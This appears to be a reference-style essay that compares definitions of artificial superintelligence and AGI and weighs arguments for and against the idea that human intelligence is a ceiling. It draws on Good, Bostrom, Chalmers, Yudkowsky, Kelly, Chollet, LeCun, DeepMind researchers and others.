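# Artificial superintelligence and the claim that human intelligence is not a ceiling

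## What artificial superintelligence means and how it differs from AGI

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that surpasses all humans in all, or virtually all, fields. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes three levels of AI capability, of which ASI is the highest. Artificial narrow intelligence performs a single function at human level or better but cannot turn to new goals and contexts, so a chess program cannot draft a contract. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can learn and carry out almost any intellectual task that a person can, but it need not surpass all humans as ASI would.

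People who expect ASI often argue that the best human minds are not the upper limit of intelligence. They point out that biology constrains human brains in ways that don't apply to computers. For example, a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal. How much evidence the argument needs depends on what "surpasses all humans" means, and researchers have used the phrase to mean quite different things.

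### From Good's machine to Bostrom's three forms

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It must therefore outdo even the cleverest person, by a wide margin, at every intellectual activity. Good then reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. This inference needs much less than his definition supplies, since it would also hold for a machine that outdid every engineer at designing machines but was hopeless at diplomacy.

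In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and skill with people among these fields, as well as creative work in science. This standard is slightly weaker than requiring superiority in all fields. The intellect might run on one computer, many computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In a 2009 piece for Edge, he changed "much smarter" to "vastly outperforms" and "practically every field" to "every significant cognitive domain".

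In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains, so an ordinary company does not qualify (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people do work that other animals cannot.

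The three forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's book for an online reading group, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, but ten people searching at once would be only slightly faster than one, because a collective needs work that can be divided into parts. Bostrom called the tasks that a form handles well its direct reach. He thought all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. This is a conjecture about what such systems would go on to build, and without it, a speed superintelligence could have ideas faster than an ordinary person but no better ones.

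### The levels of Morris and colleagues

The term AGI has been defined in several ways. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, traced it to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. From 2001 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised a plainer sense, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". After reviewing nine such proposals, the team, from Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality.

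| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | crowdsourced human labour |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | the voice assistant Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | grammar checkers | none |
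| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | the chess computer Deep Blue | none |
| 5, Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none; this cell is ASI |

The percentiles in this table compare systems with "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the ability in question. For English prose, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues did not require physical work, and they judged systems by what they could do in tests, regardless of what their owners choose to deploy.

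A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most tasks. Read literally, the top right-hand cell requires a system that outperforms everyone on most tasks. Morris and colleagues chose not to specify what share of tasks is enough. They expected it to be very high but probably short of 100%, because individual people also perform unevenly and still count as generally intelligent. They added that a superhuman system might have skills no person has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Any competence at such tasks outperforms 100% of humans, so it is weak evidence of a high level.

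### DeepMind's thresholds of 2026

*From AGI to ASI*, a later Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines AGI as AI that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines ASI as AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The report's example of such a group is tens of thousands of experts, about as many as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and cultural artefacts (textbooks, for example) of 2010. That amounts to at least 100,000 person-years of work. An ASI has to outperform the group reliably and in less time, perhaps a year or less.

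A single AI system may run as millions of copies at once, and whether that makes it an individual or an organisation has no clear answer. Bostrom could exclude firms by denying that they are intellects. Genewein and colleagues avoid the question by requiring ASI to beat both individuals and organisations. It must outperform the best that a large group recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of ideal size. The exact number of experts and the time they have matter little. In their own summary, Genewein and colleagues specify only thousands of experts and "years". They saw no need for sharp lines because they treat intelligence as a continuum, using the Legg–Hutter score as a formal measure.

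Genewein and colleagues equate AGI with the Competent level of Morris and colleagues, which is set by the median skilled adult, but they also describe it as the median individual performance of today's humans. These two definitions nearly coincide for common skills but differ greatly for professional ones. Most people don't know Japanese, for example, so a system could match the median human at translating it and still fall well short of the median skilled adult. A system could therefore be AGI under one definition years before it was AGI under the other.

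The comparison limits people to 2010 technology because better instruments, schooling and textbooks let people do more, so a bar defined only by "humans" would rise as technology improves. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at anything by building one and giving it the problem. The 2010 limit rules this out, since Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology is too little to build an ASI.

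Because the date is fixed, a system could meet the standard and still add little to what experts in 2026 achieve with their own AI assistants. The comparison is also impossible to run. The closest evidence is what real research fields achieved between 2010 and 2020, but those fields did not coordinate around one problem or limit themselves to the tools of 2010.

Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", that does not depend on a date. Under this definition, ASI is a system that performs about as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. This may set a much higher bar, because people who use AI might still contribute even when AI is far above human level. They set the definition aside partly because the name could mislead people into thinking humans would no longer be needed, when humans would still have to direct such a system towards results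 they find worthwhile.

Morris and colleagues left open whether the people compared with a machine should have tools, but their example favors allowing them. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has today's driver-assistance technology, because that is the real alternative on the road. The right choice of tools depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone deciding whether to adopt a system would compare it with people equipped as they are now, while someone asking whether human intelligence is a ceiling would exclude the machine's contribution from the human score.

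### Which humans, which tasks, what margin

Comparison groups vary at least as much as toolkits. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare the AGI definitions of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google and note that each could refer to the best human at a task, a randomly selected human or an average. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ in ability, education and access to tools. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that definitions of this type appear to succeed only by tacitly assuming a favourable comparison group.

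Some writers specify which humans they compare AI with, and their choices differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists "high-level machine intelligence", which could work in most professions about as well as a typical human, and "top human-expert dominating AI", which at least equals the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the term only for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that take several months. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, sets the bar at a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. AGI can therefore mean AI that matches an ordinary worker or AI that matches a good specialist, and some definitions of AGI or related terms come close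 to other people's definitions of ASI.

*Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft (2025), uses the broadest common definition in terms of tasks, in which AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it. OpenAI defines AGI by "economically valuable work," which is narrower and easier to measure. Morris and colleagues objected to this criterion because artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price.

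Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, widened the set of tasks beyond those humans can do. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and argues that people cannot. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random but fixed order. The scrambled signal would carry the same information, yet the child would never learn to see properly, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points. The order would make no difference to a machine without this built-in assumption. Yampolskiy concluded that humans are not general intelligences and that a true AGI would already be a superintelligence. This follows from his definition of "general", but it means that AGI no longer refers to the level at which a machine does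 what people do, which is the level most of the other definitions are meant to specify.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) starts from a similar observation, that human intelligence is a bundle of specialised abilities, but makes a different recommendation. It proposes judging AI systems by how quickly they acquire important new skills instead of by comparison with human performance. That may well be a better guide for engineers, but determining whether human ability marks a limit still requires comparing systems with humans.

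Definitions vary widely in how far AI must surpass humans to count as superhuman or superintelligent. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a study in game theory, sets a low bar. It requires a superhuman AGI to beat a representative human player in at least one game and lose to that player in none, and expert judges must not rate its play below average in any. The AGI could tie in every other game. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a much higher bar, defining the minimum for superintelligence as a large number of AGIs, each well above the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed.

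*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is unusual in giving the margin a formula. The method sorts tasks into families and computes for each family

margin = (agent's mean score − experts' mean score) ÷ standard error of the difference,

where the standard error is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. A family counts as superhuman when the margin reaches a set value such as 2, and coverage is the share of families that count. Superintelligence calls for such a margin over groups of experts in every family tested, along with further conditions on self-improvement and coordination.

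The formula measures confidence that the agent is ahead, not the size of its lead. If the agent leads by one point on average and the differences have a standard deviation of ten points, then with 25 tasks in the family the standard error is 2 and the margin is 0.5, so the agent clearly fails. With 400 tasks the standard error falls to 0.5, the margin rises to 2, and the agent passes, although its average lead is still one point. Counting in experts and years, as Genewein and colleagues do, is cruder but does express how far ahead a system is.

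### One hypothetical system under nine definitions

Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile of practitioners in every cognitive field, from tax law to topology, but doesn't match the best people in any of them. It runs as a single copy at human speed and can work on a project for several months.

| Definition | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good | not ultraintelligent | the cleverest people still beat it |
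| Bostrom, 1998 | not superintelligent | the best brains in each field beat it |
| Morris and colleagues | Expert AGI, level 3 | above the 90th percentile, below the 99th |
| Genewein and colleagues | between AGI and ASI | far above the median human, far below a large body of experts |
| METR | AGI | expert level across non-physical work |
| Top human-expert dominating AI | not reached | below the best professionals |
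| *Keep the Future Human* | full AGI | expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | not superintelligent | groups of experts outscore it |
| Yampolskiy | human-level AI, not AGI | confined to what human experts can do |

Genewein and colleagues discuss a case close to this one and remark that such a system would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two thresholds. In each field some specialist outperforms it, but it outperforms every individual person when performance is averaged over all fields, because no one is an expert in everything. Even a great chemist is a beginner at tax law. "Surpasses all humans in all fields" refers to the field-by-field comparison. Yampolskiy used the averaged one when he suggested that the AI abilities of 2020, combined in a single agent, would on average outperform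 any person across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole.

The classification also depends on how the system is run, even if its ability on any single task at normal speed stays the same. At 100 times human speed, it would qualify as a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires only a typical human mind running much faster. A million cooperating copies might qualify as a collective superintelligence, and might meet DeepMind's standard on problems that enough expert labour can solve. Extra copies might not help on problems that need an idea only the very best person in the field would have.

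### Why "all fields" is far stricter than "most fields"

The best mathematician, the best negotiator and the best novelist are different people. To surpass all humans in all fields, a system would have to outperform each of them in their own field, and falling short in even one would disqualify it. It could fall short in some fields and still qualify if the definition required only most of them.

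Suppose a system has a 95% chance of being superhuman in each of 100 fields, independently of the others. It is then practically certain to be superhuman in more than half of them, but its chance of being superhuman in all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. For an even chance of being superhuman in all 100, it would need about a 99.3% chance in each. Real fields are not independent, because a system strong in physics is likely to be strong in engineering, and this raises the chance of success in all of them. But that chance can never exceed the chance of success in the hardest field.

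If "virtually all" allows up to five failures in the same 100 fields, the chance of meeting the definition rises from 0.6% to about 62%. Bostrom's "practically every", DeepMind's "virtually all" and the "essentially all cognitive tasks" that a signatory of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence used in Asia Times all allow some failures, but none includes a number.

The two standards also require different evidence. If people still outperform a system in one field, it fails the "all" standard but could still meet the "most" standard. No finite test can confirm that a system meets the "all" standard because, as Morris and colleagues observed, nobody can list every task that a sufficiently general intelligence could perform. They proposed a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks, and they would accept a system as general for practical purposes once its remaining failures were too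 specialised to matter. Current systems have jagged capability, meaning they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so whether one meets the standard can depend solely on whether the standard says "most" or "all".

### Four separate claims

Arguments about superintelligence often slide between four claims that need different evidence.

1. AI can surpass the best humans in some fields. One good example is enough, and AlphaFold is one that Morris and colleagues give: it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids better than the world's top scientists do. Such a case disproves a human ceiling for that task alone.

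2. One AI system can surpass the best humans in all, or virtually all, fields. A collection of separate champions falls short of this. Yampolskiy's reply is that software, unlike people, can be bundled, so that one agent could pick the right program for each job. The reply works wherever a superhuman program already exists and does nothing for the fields that lack one.

3. The margin can be large. A system that edges past every specialist by a hair would reach the top level of Morris and colleagues and would fail Good's test. Percentiles of human performance are no use for this claim, since they stop at 100. It needs a scale that continues above the best person, in units such as speed, error rate or the number of experts a system can outdo.

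4. A large margin would matter in practice. Some definitions of AGI assume the effect they ought to help investigate: METR's briefing mentions versions that require $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. Under the definitions of Morris and colleagues and of Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, effect is a separate question. Genewein and colleagues warn that even a system far beyond human level would not be omnipotent and might not, for example, be able to cure ageing. Some tasks leave little room above good human play, as noughts and crosses does, and others wait on experiments, materials or other people's consent.

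## Arguments from first principles for and against minds beyond ours

Good needed only a few sentences in 1965 to argue that machines able to design machines would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the reasoning as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He used three terms. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

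1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters". Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two.

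### Testing Chalmers's premises

Chalmers gave two main reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. A critic can answer that some non-physical process drives the brain, or that evolution needed extraordinary luck. Chalmers thought both unlikely, though he did not consider the question about the brain entirely settled. Neither reason shows that AI could exceed the human level. Every human brain is an example of matter that thinks as well as a person, but there is no comparable example of a mind that outdoes the best people in every field.

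The extension premise therefore matters most for the question of a human ceiling. Chalmers based it on the idea of an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation isn't either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible. Developers have repeatedly improved machine learning, which produced today's leading AI systems, and this fits the premise well.

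Chalmers considered three objections and found none of them very plausible. The first is that people might be as intelligent as any system can be. The second is that they might be at a local maximum, with no easy path to higher intelligence. The third is that better minds might be possible but people are not clever enough to make them.

If extension is true and amplification false, machines will pass the best people and then stop improving slightly above their level. Amplification depends on an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor. This assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers named the proportionality thesis.

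If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the total gain after 49 generations is more than a hundredfold, which Chalmers offered as one possible mark of superintelligence. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains never stop, but together they come to only about 21%. Every machine designs a better machine in both cases, so that alone doesn't show that the margin over people will be large.

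Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in a piece for IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published article does define them, but its definitions assume that one measure of intelligence applies to every system. Chalmers then showed how the argument could work without that assumption. It needs one capacity that can increase itself, such as programming ability, and another that rises with it, such as a particular kind of reasoning. If the first grows explosively, so does the second. He was less confident that a capacity for wisdom or happiness would rise too. This version of the argument supports the claim that AI could surpass humans by a large margin in some fields, but leaves open whether one system could surpass them in virtually all fields.

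### The first species able to build a civilisation

Bostrom offered a reason to doubt that people sit at a peak. In a line from *Superintelligence* reproduced by the quotation site organism.earth, he called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". We filled the niche, he wrote, because we got there first. Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

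1. Starting a technological civilisation takes some minimum of intelligence.
2. Evolution raises intelligence slowly, while a civilisation develops quickly once it has started.
3. So the first species to reach the minimum will have a civilisation before it has evolved far beyond it.
4. Humans are that species, so their intelligence is probably near the minimum and is poor evidence of the maximum.

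The third step is the weak point, because anatomically modern humans lived for well over a hundred thousand years before the first cities, so intelligence cannot have been the only thing missing. In that time, human intelligence may have risen somewhat above the minimum needed for civilization, or it may have stopped rising when a cleverer brain no longer led to more surviving children. "Stupidest possible" is therefore too strong. The more modest conclusion still holds, because there is no particular reason why a brain good enough for foragers to raise children would be the best possible brain for physics.

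Even if human intelligence is far from the best possible design, a better one may not be within reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, addressed a similar worry in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He pointed out that natural selection never gave animals steel bones or wheels because no series of small, useful changes leads there, yet engineers build skyscrapers and cars. A designer can start again from different materials, so this limit on evolution need not apply to design. The popular essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* adds that the human level reflects accidents of biology, such as slow neurons and the width of the birth canal.

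### Yudkowsky's scale

The everyday scale of intelligence has a dull person near the bottom and Einstein at the top. Yudkowsky proposed a longer scale that includes other animals and puts the two humans very close together. In the version in *Plenty of Room Above Us*, the gap between Einstein and a "village idiot" is tiny compared with the gap between the village idiot and a mouse. If the scale continues upwards, a machine that reaches the dull person's level needs to improve only a little more to pass Einstein.

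Yudkowsky argues from genetics that all humans are close together in intelligence. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have the full set, which is too rare for natural selection to favour each gene strongly. Complex mental machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. Einstein's brain had the same machinery as everyone else's, slightly better tuned, and was not 100 times larger than normal.

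But the scale has no units. If it measures how many of an ordinary person's daily tasks a creature could do, the dull person and Einstein are indeed close together and the mouse is far away. If it measures contributions to physics, the dull person and the mouse both score zero and Einstein is far above them. Chalmers made a related point about his own argument, that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it doesn't. So we can't tell from the picture how large a machine's lead would be, or how soon it would pass from the dull person's level to Einstein's.

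The abilities of the smartest humans don't establish a limit for all minds. Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann mark the top of the human range, but that range covers only small variations on a single design. Yudkowsky asked why the same reasoning wouldn't show that no human can walk on the Moon, since the smartest chimpanzees failed to build rockets.

### DeepMind's "no human ceiling" assumption

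Researchers at Google DeepMind have made the absence of a ceiling part of their safety planning. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assume that AI will not stop improving when it draws level with the most capable human at a given task. They support the assumption with three claims:

- AI has already outperformed all humans at several tasks, including chess, Go and predicting protein structures.
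- AI systems are becoming more general. Deep Blue could only play chess, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could translate, answer questions and do basic arithmetic. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and scored above PhD-level humans on a set of graduate science questions.
- There is no known principled argument that AI will stop improving at the level of the best humans.

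The superhuman results show that AI can surpass the best humans in some fields. Extending this to all fields assumes that general systems will do in every field what narrow systems have done one task at a time. This was a large extrapolation when Shah and colleagues made it in 2025, since they wrote that general systems were still mostly well below human experts on many tasks.

They describe their main evidence for the last claim as "somewhat anecdotal". They looked for principled arguments for a human ceiling and found none. How much this shows depends on how likely they were to find a sound argument if one existed. Suppose someone initially gives a 50% chance that one exists. If the search had an 80% chance of finding it, the failure to find it lowers that 50% to about 17%. If the search had only a 20% chance, the 50% falls only to about 44%.

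When Shah and colleagues set out the assumption, they don't explain how they searched, so readers have little basis for choosing between those figures. The wider record helps somewhat, because philosophers have attacked the idea of thinking machines for decades and had a strong incentive to find an argument of this kind. But the best-known objections that Chalmers reviewed, such as those of J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus, are arguments that machines can't match human thought at all. They include no reason why a machine that did match it would stop there.

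AI could also hit a ceiling for practical reasons, such as running out of money or data. But for it to stall at exactly the level of the best people, something would have to tie its limit to theirs. The obvious candidate is training on human work, since a system that learns by imitating people might inherit their limits. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample for one game, Go. Yudkowsky recounts that it studied no human games, played against itself for three days and became far better than any person. Shah and colleagues also observe that many superhuman systems seem to work quite differently from people.

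Go, however, has exact rules and a definite winner. Where human judgement is the only available measure of success, as it may be in parts of ethics or literature, it is harder to rule out that an AI would inherit human limits.

The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive for DeepMind's purpose, because Shah and colleagues are deciding what to prepare for. They conclude that people alone will not be able to supervise sufficiently powerful systems, so AI will have to help. A serious possibility is enough to justify that plan, but not to justify a forecast that machines will surpass everyone at everything.

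### Kelly's objection that intelligence has no single ladder

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, rejected the picture of intelligence as a ladder. He pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and that a squirrel remembers where it left thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He concluded that intelligence has many dimensions and that the phrase "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He also argued that every engineering design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. Machines may exceed people in many dimensions, he wrote, but "no one entity will do all we do better".

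Kelly accepts that AI can outperform the best humans in some fields, but he disputes that one system can do so in all of them.

His conclusion doesn't follow from the premise about dimensions. We can score a machine and a person separately in each field. The machine is ahead on every dimension if each of its scores is higher, and checking this requires no common scale, weights or total. Having many dimensions makes it possible for the machine and the person to each lead in some field, but doesn't guarantee it. An adult chess master can be better than a particular six-year-old at chess, arithmetic, spelling and map-reading, even though these are different skills.

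The trade-off argument is better, but it compares designs with the same resources. Suppose skill in each of two fields depends on the resources devoted to it, and the best human specialist in each has 10 units and spends them all on that field. A machine that splits 10 units evenly loses to both specialists. A machine with 100 units can put 50 into each field and beat both. It would still lose to another machine that put all 100 into one field, so Kelly is right that specialists beat generalists with the same resources, but the definition of ASI only requires beating people.

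His comparison with physical machines is stronger. He noted that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average human at everything the human body does. This is evidence that combining many abilities in one machine is harder than building each separately. But engineers designed most of these machines for one job each, and Yampolskiy's point that software can be bundled applies too.

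Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a more careful version of the objection. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that no single number can summarise it without arbitrary choices. One formula might score a system at 3.56, while an equally reasonable formula with different weights gives a very different score. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and poor in others. They think people will probably keep some strengths for as long as human and machine architectures differ, though they don't rule out a system with no significant deficits.

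Their point about weights creates a problem for the usual definitions of ASI, though not for field-by-field superiority itself. Beating everyone in *all* fields requires no weighting, but beating everyone in *virtually all* fields does, because someone has to decide what counts as one field. A game-playing program leads in hundreds of fields if every board game is counted separately, but in only one if "games" is a single field. Whether a system with uneven abilities qualifies as ASI could therefore depend on how the examiner divides up human knowledge.

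Kelly also asked why people couldn't already be at the maximum. His own examples show that we aren't on some dimensions, since calculators and search engines have already passed us in arithmetic and memory. He would need a dimension on which humans have reached the limit, and he doesn't name one. His remaining argument is about practical effects, and it targets what he called "thinkism", the belief that more intelligence is all that progress requires. He objects that cells take time to grow, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. This is a good reason to expect delays in experimental science, but it doesn't establish how long they would be, because a better thinker might need fewer experiments. It also has no bearing on whether such a thinker is possible.

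### Chollet's objection that intelligence lives in culture

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Yudkowsky's reply quotes at length, the AI researcher François Chollet put the limit outside the brain. His case has roughly this form:

1. Every intelligence we know is specialised. An octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being a human.
2. A brain achieves little without the right surroundings. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape."
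3. Most human problem-solving ability resides in civilisation, in its books, computers and institutions.
4. So a better brain would not by itself achieve much more, and no single AI could build an AI greater than itself.

There are good reasons to accept the second and third premises. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *The Earthling’s Secret Weapon*, also argues that human success depends largely on the capacity to accumulate culture, and concludes that people have less to fear from an intelligence explosion than many think. Chollet added that people with exceptional IQs do not gain proportionally exceptional power, as they would if raw brainpower were decisive.

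Yudkowsky's best reply is to ask whether any argument of this type would also rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are specialised and depend on their surroundings too, and that didn't prevent the evolution of an animal that could accumulate far more culture. He also noted that the difference between an ordinary person and a genius is a poor guide to what a brain 100 times larger, or a million times faster, could do. And an AI need not develop cut off from civilisation, because it can read what people have already written down.

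Yudkowsky then generalises from Go. People built up their knowledge of the game together over a long history, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it alone. He sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't do the same with human science, though he allows that someone might produce one. The argument again rests on not having found a counterargument. A fairly obvious candidate is that AlphaGo Zero could play as many games as it liked inside a computer, whereas much of science depends on slow experiments in the world.

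Chollet's argument is mainly relevant to how large a machine's lead would be and how much it would matter. If human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation, it is fairer to compare an AI with a civilisation than with a person. Genewein and colleagues set a similar standard when they compare an ASI with tens of thousands of experts. Yudkowsky doubts that large groups are as formidable as one might expect from their size. He cites a chess game in which the world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online with help from four chess masters. One game played by a loosely organised crowd is weak evidence about a well-run laboratory, but it does show that a group's ability isn't simply the sum of its members' abilities.

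*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes a definition of intelligence meant to allow comparisons between machines and people. Chollet's later view comes closer to a true ceiling. In a post quoted by the blogger Alex Towell in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning that there is a limit to how efficiently any system can turn experience into skill. He compared improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where the gains are marginal past a certain point. Towell reads him as holding that humans are already close to the limit.

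Even if that is right, a limit on efficiency does not limit performance. If two students learn equally well from each hour of study, the one who studies for a million hours will still end up ahead of the one who studies for a thousand. According to Towell, Chollet answers that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from external tools. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables but doesn't let anyone consider how all 500 interact at once. He thinks this is why AlphaFold succeeded at predicting protein structures after people with supercomputers had struggled for decades. AlphaFold shows at least that a machine can outdo people who have good tools, though only on one problem.

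### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

In December 2025 Yann LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". People are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to explore many sequences of moves. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he granted that people are general across the problems they can imagine, but said there are many they cannot imagine.

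Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that no finite system can be best at everything. But he regards human brains as approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He therefore thinks brains can in principle learn anything computable. He found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone build a 747.

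LeCun and his co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Yudkowsky compares three ways of predicting a coin to show that one method can be more general than another without being universal. The first always gives heads a 73% chance. The second, Laplace's rule, estimates the chance of heads as (heads seen + 1) ÷ (tosses seen + 2), so it can learn the bias of any coin. The third is a person, who can also notice that the results keep repeating as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads for every toss. Each predictor handles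 more kinds of coin than the one before, but none handles every possible sequence. Humans can therefore be very general compared with other animals, as Hassabis says, and still be narrow compared with everything that could be learned, as LeCun says.

LeCun does not argue for a human ceiling. If evolution shaped people into specialists, something else should be able to do better at many tasks. He and his co-authors even propose that the field aim for an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do. But they doubt that a single all-purpose model is a sensible way to get there, and would use separate AIs for tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

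That doubt concerns whether *one* system can lead in all fields, and the answer again depends on definitions. They note that some AI models already send each input to a specialised part of the network. If a collection of specialised systems with a common entry point counts as one system, their argument does not rule out ASI.

Hassabis's view may be more helpful to someone who believes human intelligence is a ceiling. If people could learn anything computable given enough time, a machine might never understand anything that people could not, in principle, understand too, a line of thought that the physicist David Deutsch has taken further. The machine's advantages would then lie in speed, memory and accuracy, which could still be decisive when a problem would take a person a thousand years.

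### Newport's objection that nobody knows how

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he writes. "We don't even know if they're possible." If they are, he thinks many key innovations are still missing, and just enlarging large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, will not be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that the models will find these innovations themselves as a story futurists have told since Good.

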